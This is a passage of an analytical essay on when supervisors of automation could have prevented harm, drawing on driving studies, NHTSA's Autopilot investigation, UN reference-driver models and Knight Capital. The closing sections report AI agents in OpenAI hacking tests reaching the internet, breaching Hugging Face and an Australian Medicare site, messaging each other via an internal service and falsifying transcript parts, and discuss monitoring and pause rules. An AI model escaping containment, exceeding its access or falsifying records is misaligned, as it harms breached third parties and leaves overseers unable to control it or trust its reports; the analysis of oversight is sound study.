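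In a simulator experiment with 64 drivers, McDonald and colleagues tested how much an alert helps. Each driver supervised a Level 2 car travelling at 65 mph, 1 s behind another vehicle. After 5 miles, the vehicle ahead either braked or changed lanes and revealed a stalled car 5 s or 10 s away. Some drivers got a sound and a visual takeover request, while others got no indication that the automation had failed.

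The alert made no statistically significant difference to takeover time or to how close drivers came to a collision, although the median takeover time was longer without it in every condition. McDonald and colleagues call this a "best case scenario" because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused. They also left out the 11 drives that ended in a crash. The experiment suggests drivers who are watching can often manage without an alert, but it is poor evidence about drivers who have stopped watching.

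### The Autopilot crashes

The largest official collection of such timings comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. In August 2021 it began investigating Teslas that had hit stationary emergency vehicles while Autopilot was on. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) analyses 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than 1 s before impact, but NHTSA does not report how many times it gave up control that late. In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of 8 s before impact.

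Fortune (2022) reported that Autopilot switched off less than 1 s before impact, and that drivers could have seen the hazard 8 s before impact. A driver's lawyer could use the first figure to argue that nobody could have taken over in time, while Tesla's lawyer could use the second to argue that the driver had time to see a fire engine. The 8 s figure is better evidence of what an attentive driver could have done, because a Level 2 driver has to act before the system switches off. The shorter figure shows that these drivers could not have relied on Autopilot's switching off as a warning. Forward collision warnings sounded in most of the crashes, but only immediately before impact.

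By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives timings for 109 of these. The hazard was visible for at least 5 s before the crash in 59 of the 109, or 54 per cent. The last column of the table applies the braking figures from the lorry example.

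| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Response window at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | 8 s or more |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 3 to 8 s |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 0 to 3 s |
| Less than 2 s | 8 | None |

An attentive driver could almost certainly have avoided most of the 59 crashes. The 42 crashes with 2 to 5 s are harder to judge, because the result depends on the car's speed and the assumed reaction time. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), an attentive driver would have had adequate time to "avoid or mitigate" all 211 crashes. That is plausible for the fastest crashes only because it includes mitigation.

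In 82 per cent of 135 incidents, drivers did not brake or braked less than 1 s before the crash. A manufacturer can use this to argue that the drivers neglected their duty, much as Tesla argued about McGee.

NHTSA used the same figures as evidence of a defect in the car. If so many drivers missed hazards in plain view, they were probably not watching, yet they had met Autopilot's requirements for staying engaged. In 11 earlier crashes with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel. Nine of the cars gave no alert about the driver's engagement until the last minute before the crash, and four gave none at all during that use of Autopilot.

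NHTSA also compared Autopilot with systems from other manufacturers. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, and switched its steering off if they persisted. Those systems let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on drivers' attention with a design that encouraged them to trust the car. In its view, a system can be defective even if drivers misuse it, especially when the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

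The two uses of the figures are compatible, because a crash that an attentive driver could have avoided can still result partly from a design that makes drivers inattentive. The fact that the hazard was visible for 8 s shows what an attentive driver could have done, but not why the real driver was inattentive.

In 55 crashes, drivers appeared to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. Of these crashes, 43 happened less than 5 s after the driver's input switched off the steering. Measuring the time these drivers had to react from the moment of handover would include seconds in which they apparently did not know the automatic steering was off.

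### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Many philosophers explain why an inattentive driver is to blame by looking for an earlier point at which the driver had control, a method they call tracing. It works in the opposite direction to the last clear chance rule. According to Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* (2016), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that we need tracing whenever someone is responsible for an action despite lacking the right kind of control over it.

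Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, give the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party and is then too impaired to avoid a pedestrian on the way home. As with the drunk driver in the earlier example, the blame goes back to the choice to drink, because Dan controlled that choice and should have known what might follow. Tracing therefore has two requirements at the earlier time:

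- The person controlled what they did. On the account that Fischer and Tognazzini use, this means roughly that the action came from a process of the person's own that could recognise reasons and respond to them.
- The person could reasonably have been expected to know the likely results.

In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) argues that the knowledge requirement is not met in many cases where we want to trace blame to an earlier choice, because the person could not reasonably have foreseen the outcome when making it. We then have to give up tracing, change the knowledge requirement or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

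One of his cases resembles a supervisor who freezes in an emergency. Timpe (2018) quotes it in full in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*. Paulina is in a park in Florida with her two-year-old son when an alligator approaches him. She is too frightened to move, and the alligator takes the boy. Years earlier, she could have had therapy for her fear of reptiles, but she had no plans for children then and no reason to think the fear would ever stop her from saving a son.

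Fischer and Tognazzini reply that a person need not foresee an outcome in detail to be responsible for it. They discuss another of Vargas's cases, in which a teenager called Jeff makes himself rude to impress girls and years later dismisses employees cruelly. Jeff could not have foreseen those dismissals, but Fischer and Tognazzini think it is enough that he could have foreseen that a rude person would treat some people badly.

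This reply is convincing for Jeff, but it depends on how broadly one describes the outcome. Everyone who starts a car can foresee that driving might injure someone. If that were enough, drivers would be responsible for every injury they caused, however careful they had been. To be responsible, a driver must at least have been able to foresee the kind of failure that led to the harm.

Some philosophers think tracing is unnecessary. Flummer cites Matt King's argument that recklessness or negligence fully explains why people like Dan are responsible. King's approach is closer to how a court would describe the case, but it still requires deciding whether the earlier conduct was reckless or negligent. For a supervisor, that again depends largely on what they could have foreseen.

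### A driver who texts and a driver whose attention fades

The driver who typed a message meets both requirements. They chose to pick up the phone and could have waited. Any driver should know that someone who is not watching the road may hit something, so this driver did not need to foresee a lorry at that particular spot. If the lorry was visible for 7 s, putting the phone away would probably have prevented the crash, so the blame traces back to the decision to type.

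Now suppose another driver has supervised the same car for an hour, and the car has made no errors. The driver's eyes are on the road, but their mind has wandered and they notice the lorry too late to stop. An attentive person would have stopped, so both drivers get the same verdict if the clock starts when the lorry comes into view. Under tracing they get different verdicts, because the second driver never decided to stop paying attention.

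Timpe observes that tracing is easiest when someone has deliberated, like a student who decides to go to a party instead of studying for a test, and much harder when the failure comes from a habit or disposition. The second driver deliberately switched the automation on an hour earlier, but that choice justifies blame only if the driver could have foreseen that a long period of faultless automation would make them stop paying attention.

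A driver who had noticed their mind drifting on earlier trips could have foreseen that it would happen again, and so could one who noticed it ten minutes before the crash and carried on. Such a driver deserves some of the blame. A driver on their first long trip has a much better excuse, particularly if the car gave no attention warnings. The system's name may also have misled them, since NHTSA found that "Autopilot" suggests the driver does not need to be in control.

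For a driver who had no such warning, the most reasonable of Vargas's options is to accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose. The manufacturer may still be to blame for the design, because a company with records of hundreds of crashes can foresee fading attention far better than a driver on a first long trip.

### How the public assigns blame

The public seems to distinguish much less between these two drivers. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment with 250 people with driving licences. Each person read one of five stories, with 50 people per story. In every story, a partially automated car drove well for a long time and then suddenly needed the driver to take over. The driver failed to, and the car crashed.

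The stories differed only in what the driver had been doing. In one, the driver was not distracted. In the others, the driver had been distracted for seconds or minutes, either by the car's entertainment system or by mind-wandering. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the driver's awareness and ability to take control, then how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were. Beckers and colleagues excluded 12 people who failed attention checks.

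| Comparison | Difference in points | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of a distracted driver, compared with an undistracted one | −30.9 | −34.9 to −25.8 |
| Responsibility of a distracted driver, compared with an undistracted one | +10.2 | 0.3 to 21.5 |
| Effect of the length of distraction on the driver's responsibility | 3.8 | −0.5 to 7.6 |
| Effect of the cause of distraction on responsibility | −4.4 | −10.3 to 1.9 |
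| Responsibility of the manufacturer, compared with the driver | −55.6 | −70.4 to −36.2 |

Participants understood that distraction made drivers less aware and rated less aware drivers as less able to take control. But they did not hold these drivers less responsible or shift blame to the car or its manufacturer. Many reasoned that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and had failed to do so, and they judged the driver on that basis whether or not the driver could still have prevented the crash.

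The experiment is good evidence that people blame drivers heavily even when they doubt the drivers' ability, but weaker evidence that people treat texting and mind-wandering alike. The confidence interval allows for a difference of about 10 points, and no participant read both stories, so none could compare them. Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants how hard it is to supervise automation for long periods, and about four in five participants had rarely or never driven a partially automated car. Jurors who heard an expert explain this difficulty might judge differently.

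### How responsible drivers feel

Drivers' sense of responsibility may not correspond well to their ability either. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues put 24 people from Delft University of Technology in a driving simulator. The car overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at 50 km/h, and the participants could only steer. In each of eight automated drives, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene to prevent a collision.

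In half of these drives, the driver and the automation shared the steering throughout. In the other half, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel hard enough to override it. Afterwards, drivers rated from 1 to 10 how responsible they had felt. George and colleagues had predicted that drivers would feel more responsible if they took over more often or moved the car further from its planned path, but the results supported neither prediction.

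A wider search of the data also suggested that drivers who reacted later felt more responsible when steering was shared, and that those who steered harder felt more responsible when they had to override the automation. George and colleagues suggest that people may notice late or large interventions more. If so, a driver who corrects the car early and gently may feel less responsible than one who barely avoids a crash, even though the first driver supervised better.

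Either of these links could easily be due to chance, because George and colleagues tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests, and both results were only just statistically significant. The study gives firmer evidence that drivers reacted sooner when they shared the steering throughout, although the researchers detected the driver's first response differently in the two conditions. If that result holds up, manufacturers could shorten reactions to silent failures by keeping drivers involved in the steering.

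### Evidence that would settle the facts

Researchers could measure how often supervisors miss hazards that an attentive person would see, although no measurement can decide how much attention we may fairly demand of a supervisor. They would need cars that record the road, the driver's gaze, any alerts and the driver's actions on a single clock. The records should include cases where the driver intervened in time. NHTSA started from crashes, so we cannot tell from its figures whether drivers missed one visible hazard in a hundred or one in a million.

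The crash records have gaps. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police report.

Researchers should also compare supervisors with people driving manually. Suppose 1 in 10,000 manual drivers hits a stationary lorry that has been in view for 8 s, and 4 in 10,000 supervisors do. If the drivers and roads were otherwise alike, about three-quarters of the supervisors' crashes would be due to supervising instead of driving. If the two rates were equal, it would be much harder to blame the automation for the supervisors' inattention.

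To test the effect of time directly, researchers could randomly assign drivers to supervise an automated car on a test track for either five minutes or an hour. The automation would then fail once per driver, without warning, as the car approached a soft dummy vehicle. Before setting off, the drivers could predict how attentive they would be at the end. If most drivers greatly overestimated how attentive they would be after an hour, that would support Vargas's objection to blaming them for switching the automation on.

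## Whose reaction time is the measure

Once a court has chosen when the clock starts, it must still decide how quickly the supervisor should have responded. It could use the reaction time of the actual person, an average person, a slow but ordinary person, or an ideal person who is always attentive.

Suppose a driver gets a takeover request 6 s before reaching a stationary lorry and has to start braking within 4 s. Suppose also that this driver could not have started braking in less than 4.2 s. The table uses the illustrative distribution from earlier, which has a median of 2.5 s.

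| Whose reaction time | Time to start braking | Could the driver have prevented the collision? |
|---|---|---|
| The actual driver | 4.2 s | No |
| An average (median) driver | 2.5 s | Yes |
| A slow but ordinary driver (90th percentile) | 4.5 s | No |
| An ideal attentive driver | 1.2 s | Yes |

The actual driver's reaction time is the most direct measure of ability, but nobody can measure it reliably after a crash, and using it as the standard would excuse drivers who were slow because they had been drinking. A median standard avoids both problems, but half of all drivers would fail it even at their best. Of the three standards, engineers have defined the ideal driver most precisely, because regulators need a benchmark for automated cars.

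### Two reference drivers

A reference driver is a model of a human driver used to judge whether a crash was preventable. The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping offers two such models as guidance. They cover three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one, or the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes.

If the reference driver avoids a collision in a simulation, the situation counts as preventable, and the automated car should avoid the collision too. Otherwise the situation counts as unpreventable. An automated car may still be able to avoid some "unpreventable" collisions, and the regulation requires it to do so if it safely can.

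The first model represents a "competent and careful" driver who can only brake. When another car cuts in, the model works as follows:

1. The driver ignores the other car while its centre stays within 0.375 m of the centre of its lane.
2. Once the car moves further, the driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk.
3. The driver takes another 0.75 s to start braking.
4. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 s.
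5. Braking takes 0.6 s to build up to about 7.6 m/s².

The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. It first checks whether the other car could enter the driver's path before the driver has passed it:

side gap ÷ sideways speed < (gap ahead + length of both cars) ÷ closing speed + 0.1 s

If so, the model compares the gap ahead with two distances, where u is the driver's speed and v is the other car's:

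safe distance = 0.75u + u² ÷ 8 − v² ÷ 14 + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75u + u² ÷ 12 − v² ÷ 14

The model is "fuzzy" because the risk rises gradually from 0 to 1 between these distances. The model subtracts a 2 m margin from the gap before calculating the risk. At 30 m/s, behind a car doing 20 m/s, the modelled driver brakes at any gap below about 110 m. Braking increases as the gap shrinks, reaching a comfortable 4 m/s² at about 71 m. When the gap falls below 20 m, a second measure of risk increases the braking further, up to a maximum of 6 m/s². The driver takes 0.75 s to react.

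### One cut-in and two verdicts

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s. A car in the next lane is 24 m ahead, travelling at 20 m/s, and starts to move sideways into the automated car's lane at a steady 1 m/s. Both cars are 1.8 m wide and 4.5 m long, and the lanes are 3.5 m wide. The table follows the first model.

| Time since the other car began to move across | What happens | Gap |
|---|---|---|
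| 0 s | The other car leaves the centre of its lane | 24.0 m |
| 0.38 s | It passes the 0.375 m limit, and the driver begins to perceive the risk | 20.3 m |
| 0.78 s | The driver has perceived the risk | 16.3 m |
| 1.53 s | The brakes come on, with a time to collision of 0.9 s | 8.8 m |
| 2.13 s | Braking reaches full strength | 3.2 m |
| 2.71 s | The cars collide with a speed difference of 3.3 m/s | 0 m |

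The first model therefore classifies this collision as unpreventable. If the initial gap had been 25 m, the modelled driver would have avoided the other car by about 0.3 m.

In the Fuzzy Safety Model, by contrast, the driver avoids the collision. The driver starts to react as soon as the other car moves across, and brakes 0.75 s later, when the gap is still 16.5 m. Even braking at a comfortable 4 m/s², the driver needs only about 14 m to match the other car's speed. A manufacturer whose car had this collision would therefore have to choose the first model to claim that a competent and careful driver would have had it too.

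### The test on 38 near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes selected from recordings in a large American study of everyday driving. In each one, another vehicle cut in abruptly and an undistracted driver braked in time.

The researchers reconstructed each event on a computer, removed the driver's braking so that the car continued at a constant speed, and used each model to determine when the car would brake. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision.

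| Result | "Competent and careful" model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 events | 28 events |
| Braked later than the human | 27 events | 10 events |
| Did not brake | 4 events | None |
| Median difference from the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | None |

The three collisions happened when the other vehicle moved across quickly. The first model's driver always waits until the other vehicle has moved a fixed distance sideways, then takes another 1.15 s to brake, however fast that vehicle is moving. Real drivers seem to use more cues, since 63 per cent of them braked while the other vehicle was still wholly in its own lane. In the worked example, a driver who braked half a second earlier than the first model's driver would have avoided the collision with about 4 m to spare.

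Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model isn't careful enough and the second is too careful. The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger. The sample contains only drivers who avoided a crash, so some equally competent drivers might have crashed in the same situations. But only 3 of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes, so leaving them out probably made little difference.

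The near-crashes are less useful for judging whether the Fuzzy Safety Model brakes too early. Drivers who see a cut-in coming and slow down gently do not have near-crashes, so the sample leaves out many of the most careful drivers. Better evidence comes from the model's behaviour in ordinary motorway traffic, where it often braked for vehicles that never left their lane. In one of the 38 events, it braked for a vehicle still two lanes away.

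Mattas and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, found that the Fuzzy Safety Model, which they had designed themselves, was the most suitable of four models. They tested it on ordinary traffic rather than near-crashes. Their main argument is still a good one. Good drivers often avoid emergencies by slowing down early, and a model that allows only for emergency braking ignores this skill.

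### A driver who never looks away

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has developed a different reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired road user with their eyes on the conflict". This driver is sober, alert and always looking at whatever is about to become dangerous.

Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, explains that the NIEON driver starts to respond when surprised, meaning when something happens that the driver did not expect given their beliefs about the traffic. Those beliefs depend on the situation and on the driver's experience. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the car alongside will change lanes. The car then drifts in a way that is 20 times as likely if it is changing lanes as if it is not. The driver should now put the chance at about 17 per cent. If the car had been indicating and the driver had put the chance at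 30 per cent beforehand, the same drift would raise it to about 90 per cent.

A surprise-based model therefore doesn't require a fixed limit such as 0.375 m, which makes it promising for deciding when to start timing the reaction. Olleja objects that the model captures surprise but not urgency. A car two lanes away may do something unexpected without creating any need to brake.

Waymo has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it wants to show that its cars are safer than people. NIEON is a harder benchmark to beat than an average driver, since no real driver watches the right thing all the time. But Waymo also gains if regulators adopt a standard that its cars already meet and its competitors' cars do not. Independent researchers should test NIEON on real near-crashes, as Olleja and colleagues did with the UN models.

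### What the newer UN rules leave open

In 2026 the United Nations adopted broader rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News (2026), these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules do not settle how to measure that driver's performance.

A proposed text for the accompanying guidance calls the competent and careful driver a general concept and a "technology-neutral comparator", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under this text, manufacturers should explain how they define and apply the concept, including how they allow for differences between countries. They may use a reference driver, data on how people behave, or several approaches together, none of which is presumed to be better. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) shows that the guidance was still on a UN working group's agenda in October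 2026.

Leaving the method open is sensible because the first UN model performed poorly, and it lets manufacturers adopt better models as researchers develop them. But it also lets a manufacturer choose the model that favours its car. In the worked example, that choice decided whether the collision counted as preventable. Requiring manufacturers to explain their choice helps only if the approval authority has the expertise to challenge it.

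### A target for machines and a standard for people

Deciding how safe a machine should be is partly a political question. The Scottish Law Commission discusses three options: safer than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, and as safe as a driver who is never at fault in an accident. Some respondents to its consultation thought all three were too low.

Comparing machines with an ideal driver makes sense because an average based on crash statistics includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and because a manufacturer can improve a machine that falls short. But Olleja points out that setting the target too high could delay systems that would already reduce the number of people hurt on the roads.

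Both UN reference drivers are already watching the road when the danger appears, whereas a Level 3 user may be reading a book. If a takeover request comes 4 s before the lorry, a driver who reacts in 1.15 s stops easily. With the illustrative distribution for takeovers, only 31 per cent of drivers would stop in time. A reaction time of 1.15 s is a fair target for the machine, but judging users by it would mean blaming about seven in ten of them for a collision they could not have prevented.

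*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* states the view of the FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. A regulator who respects that principle still has to choose a human reaction time for the handover, and the effects of that choice depend on what the reaction time is used for.

| Purpose of the standard | Effect of choosing a fast driver | Effect of choosing a slow driver |
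|---|---|---|
| Testing an automated car | The car has to avoid more collisions | The car has to avoid fewer collisions |
| Judging a supervisor | The supervisor is to blame for more collisions | The supervisor is to blame for fewer collisions |
| Designing a handover | The car may give less time | The car has to give more time |

A manufacturer could try to benefit from this by assuming a slow reaction time when it tests its car and a fast one when it judges its customers. It could then excuse the car for a collision that it would blame on a user, while claiming to compare both with a "human driver".

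Comparison with an ideal driver can still help a supervisor's defence. If someone who was sober, alert and watching the hazard throughout could not have braked in time, an ordinary supervisor almost certainly couldn't have either. But an ideal driver's success is little evidence of what someone who was entitled to look away could have done. The first UN model is unsuitable even for the defence, because real people avoided three collisions that it did not.

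### The case for and against a slow percentile

A slow but ordinary driver is a better standard for judging supervisors. The next table shows how the choice of percentile affects the lorry example.

| Percentile | Time allowed to start braking | Collision counts as preventable if the request comes at least | Drivers too slow for the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 2.5 s | 4.5 s ahead | 1 in 2 |
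| 90th | 4.5 s | 6.5 s ahead | 1 in 10 |
| 95th | 5.2 s | 7.2 s ahead | 1 in 20 |
| 99th | 7.1 s | 9.1 s ahead | 1 in 100 |

The main argument for a slow percentile is that it protects people who do their best. Under a median standard, a court would often blame drivers for being slower than average, which is no sign of carelessness. A slow percentile is especially appropriate in a criminal trial, where wrongly convicting a careful driver is worse than acquitting a careless one. It also gives designers who must use the same figure a strong reason to allow more time.

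One objection to a slow standard is that it excuses people who could easily have acted. If the takeover request comes 7 s ahead, 94 per cent of drivers can stop in time, but the 95th percentile standard excuses everyone, including a quick driver who heard the request and ignored it. Raising the percentile protects more slow drivers but makes this problem worse.

Researchers also know least about the slowest drivers. In an experiment with 20 participants, the 95th percentile depends almost entirely on the slowest one or two. As Olleja notes, drivers also tend to respond only as quickly as they consider good enough, so the recorded time at a slow percentile may be far longer than they would need in an emergency.

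Combining percentiles creates another difficulty. An expert might assume that the driver was at the slow 90th percentile for noticing the request, for moving to the controls and for choosing what to do. If the three are unrelated, only 1 driver in 1,000 is that slow at all of them. The expert should therefore take the percentile from the total response time, not add up a slow figure for each stage. The same effect can make a standard for automated cars stricter than it appears. A car that has to match the safest 20 per cent of drivers on each of three unrelated measures has to do what only 8 drivers in 1,000 manage.

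Courts can answer the objection about drivers who ignore a takeover request by checking the car's records to see whether the driver tried to respond. A slow percentile of takeover times is a fair test for drivers who tried, but it should not protect those who watched a lorry approach and did nothing.

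## Software that acts before its supervisors are alerted

Using a slow percentile of reaction time protects drivers who try to brake in time, but no percentile matters if the alert comes after the harm. Software can do damage for minutes before anyone who could have stopped it finds out, or finish weeks before they do. The response window is then negative, and even a supervisor who reacted instantly would fail the basic test.

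### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software error cost the US stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. According to the US securities regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), a technician had put new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the exchanges. The eighth still had old code that no longer kept track of how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

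Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming the error as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the old code, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, so someone who read the emails might not have worried. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC nevertheless found that a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the loss.

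Counting from the first email, Knight had 89 minutes to prevent the faulty trades. This is a fair way to judge the firm, which could have turned the emails into alerts, but it is less fair to the employees who received them, because no procedure required anyone to act on them.

Once trading began, senior staff quickly saw a large number of shares building up in one account. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they could not easily tell where the shares came from. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which triggered the old code on those servers too.

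Knight's staff, like the 737 MAX crews, had to diagnose a fault while it was still doing damage. Disconnecting the servers from the market would have stopped the orders without a diagnosis, but Knight had no procedure for when to do so.

### Nine days to trace an attack

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model uses other software to carry out a task in many steps. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing how well these agents could hack and had meant to keep them off the internet.

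The next table follows OpenAI's technical report and counts days from 11 July, when the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face.

| Date | Days from the first breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | 46 before | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | 14 before | A monitoring tool gives an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
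| 5 July | 6 before | After another alert, staff take a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | 4 before | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | 3 before | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | 0 to 2 after | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | 5 after | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | 8 after | An alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and staff start to stop the tests |
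| 20 July | 9 after | OpenAI links its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended. Hugging Face had caught and contained it without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

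Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, but staff had known for weeks that agents were getting around their restrictions. Whether OpenAI was alerted too late depends on whether those earlier warnings count as alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the episode as a failure to act on several warnings.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI interrupted its tests after the second alert, but within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet through a previously unknown weakness. A pause would have had to last until OpenAI could reliably contain the agents. It would also have helped if the responders had passed on what they knew. On 27 June they found that agents were exchanging messages through an internal service, but even after the second alert, the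 leaders responsible for incidents did not understand why this mattered.

On 19 July, staff began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, agents gained full control of one of the machines running OpenAI's internal services. Staff probably spent most of that time investigating, so a standard reaction time of 1.5 s, or even 10 s, would be useless for judging their response.

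The evidence for the attack is stronger than the evidence for what OpenAI's staff knew. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by outside researchers who spent six days at the company, found that about 700 agents took part. But METR did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the evidence for when the alerts occurred comes from OpenAI's own account. That account is fairly credible because it includes warnings that OpenAI would have had good reason to leave out.

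### A breach found eight weeks later

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from documents released to parliament. The agent was researching medical spending when it opened non-public files at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time (18 June UTC).

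| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | At least 29 days |
| From the email to a member of staff seeing it | 35.5 hours |
| From seeing it to confirming the weakness in the website | About 4 days |

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) explains that OpenAI found the breach only because it began reviewing old tests after the attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, the alert might have come much later or not at all. The website's owners had not noticed the breach either. Australia's prime minister said investigators would look into why government systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

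OpenAI sent its warning to an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Like Knight's 97 emails, the warning reached the right organisation but at first alerted no one. Investigators measuring alert latency should therefore record when a person who could act learned of the problem, as well as when a machine or company sent the message.

### Stopping the act and limiting the damage

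The claim that a supervisor "could have prevented" harm by software may mean that the supervisor could have set an automatic stop beforehand, stopped the act while it was under way, or limited the damage afterwards. A supervisor may have only one of these abilities.

Knight's staff could have stopped the faulty trades at any point in the 45 minutes. OpenAI's staff were technically able to end the tests during the attack on Hugging Face, but they had received no alert about the attack. In the Australian case, the agent had finished nearly eight weeks before OpenAI recorded what it had done, so it was too late to stop it.

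OpenAI could still have limited the damage in Australia. The weakness in the website remained after the agent had finished, and someone else could have found it. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before telling Services Australia. Limits on human reaction time do not explain that delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its handling of the incident.

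The content of a late warning matters too. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence of the agent accessing credentials, such as passwords or keys. In a later statement, summarised by IT-Online, it listed credentials among the things the agent retrieved. If the later account is right, the email gave Services Australia less reason to replace the credentials quickly. In its review, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

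By 20 July, OpenAI could do less for Hugging Face. When OpenAI got in touch about the stolen credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

### Stops that need no human reaction

A trading halt is an intervention that people decide on in advance. They choose something to measure, such as a share's price or a firm's losses, and a limit at which trading must stop. Exchanges can halt trading in a share or a whole market, and brokers can block their own orders. Because a machine applies the limit, the human response time drops out of the basic test:

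machine detection time + machine response time ≤ time from the fault to the point of no return

The person contributes earlier, when there is time to think. In the terms of the strategic logics, the person chooses a strategy and the machine carries it out without the delay of human reaction time.

Knight had put a limit of $2 million on the account that collected the faulty trades, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. The table is based on the assumption that these positions grew at a steady rate and that the loss grew in proportion.

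| Time until the orders stop | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 1 min | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 min | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 min | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

On these assumptions, the account passed its limit in less than a second. No human could have enforced that limit, but an automatic block might have. The table also shows that the loss became unavoidable gradually. Disconnecting the servers after 5 minutes would have been too late to prevent a loss of $51 million, but would have prevented the other $409 million.

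An automatic stop works only if it measures the right thing. Knight had a control on the prices of its orders, but the control didn't apply to the 212 orders behind the loss because they had arrived before the market opened. Limits can also be too strict. A broker that halts whenever trading is unusually heavy will sometimes stop serving its customers on the days they most need to trade.

AI agents may also interfere with the records that a monitor relies on. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Even so, an automatic stop should rely on records the agents cannot change.

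After the attack, OpenAI introduced rules under which its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued although staff had confirmed that something was wrong. OpenAI is also developing a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

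According to the record of 11 July, agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC, shared stolen credentials at 05:04 and first ran their own commands on its servers at 16:07. If a monitor had detected the first of these events at once and both 30-minute periods in these rules had run in full, the pause would have come at 05:38, too late to protect the first credentials but more than ten hours before the first commands. Nothing would have protected Hugging Face during that hour, whereas automatic systems keep a nuclear reactor safe during its operators' 30 minutes.

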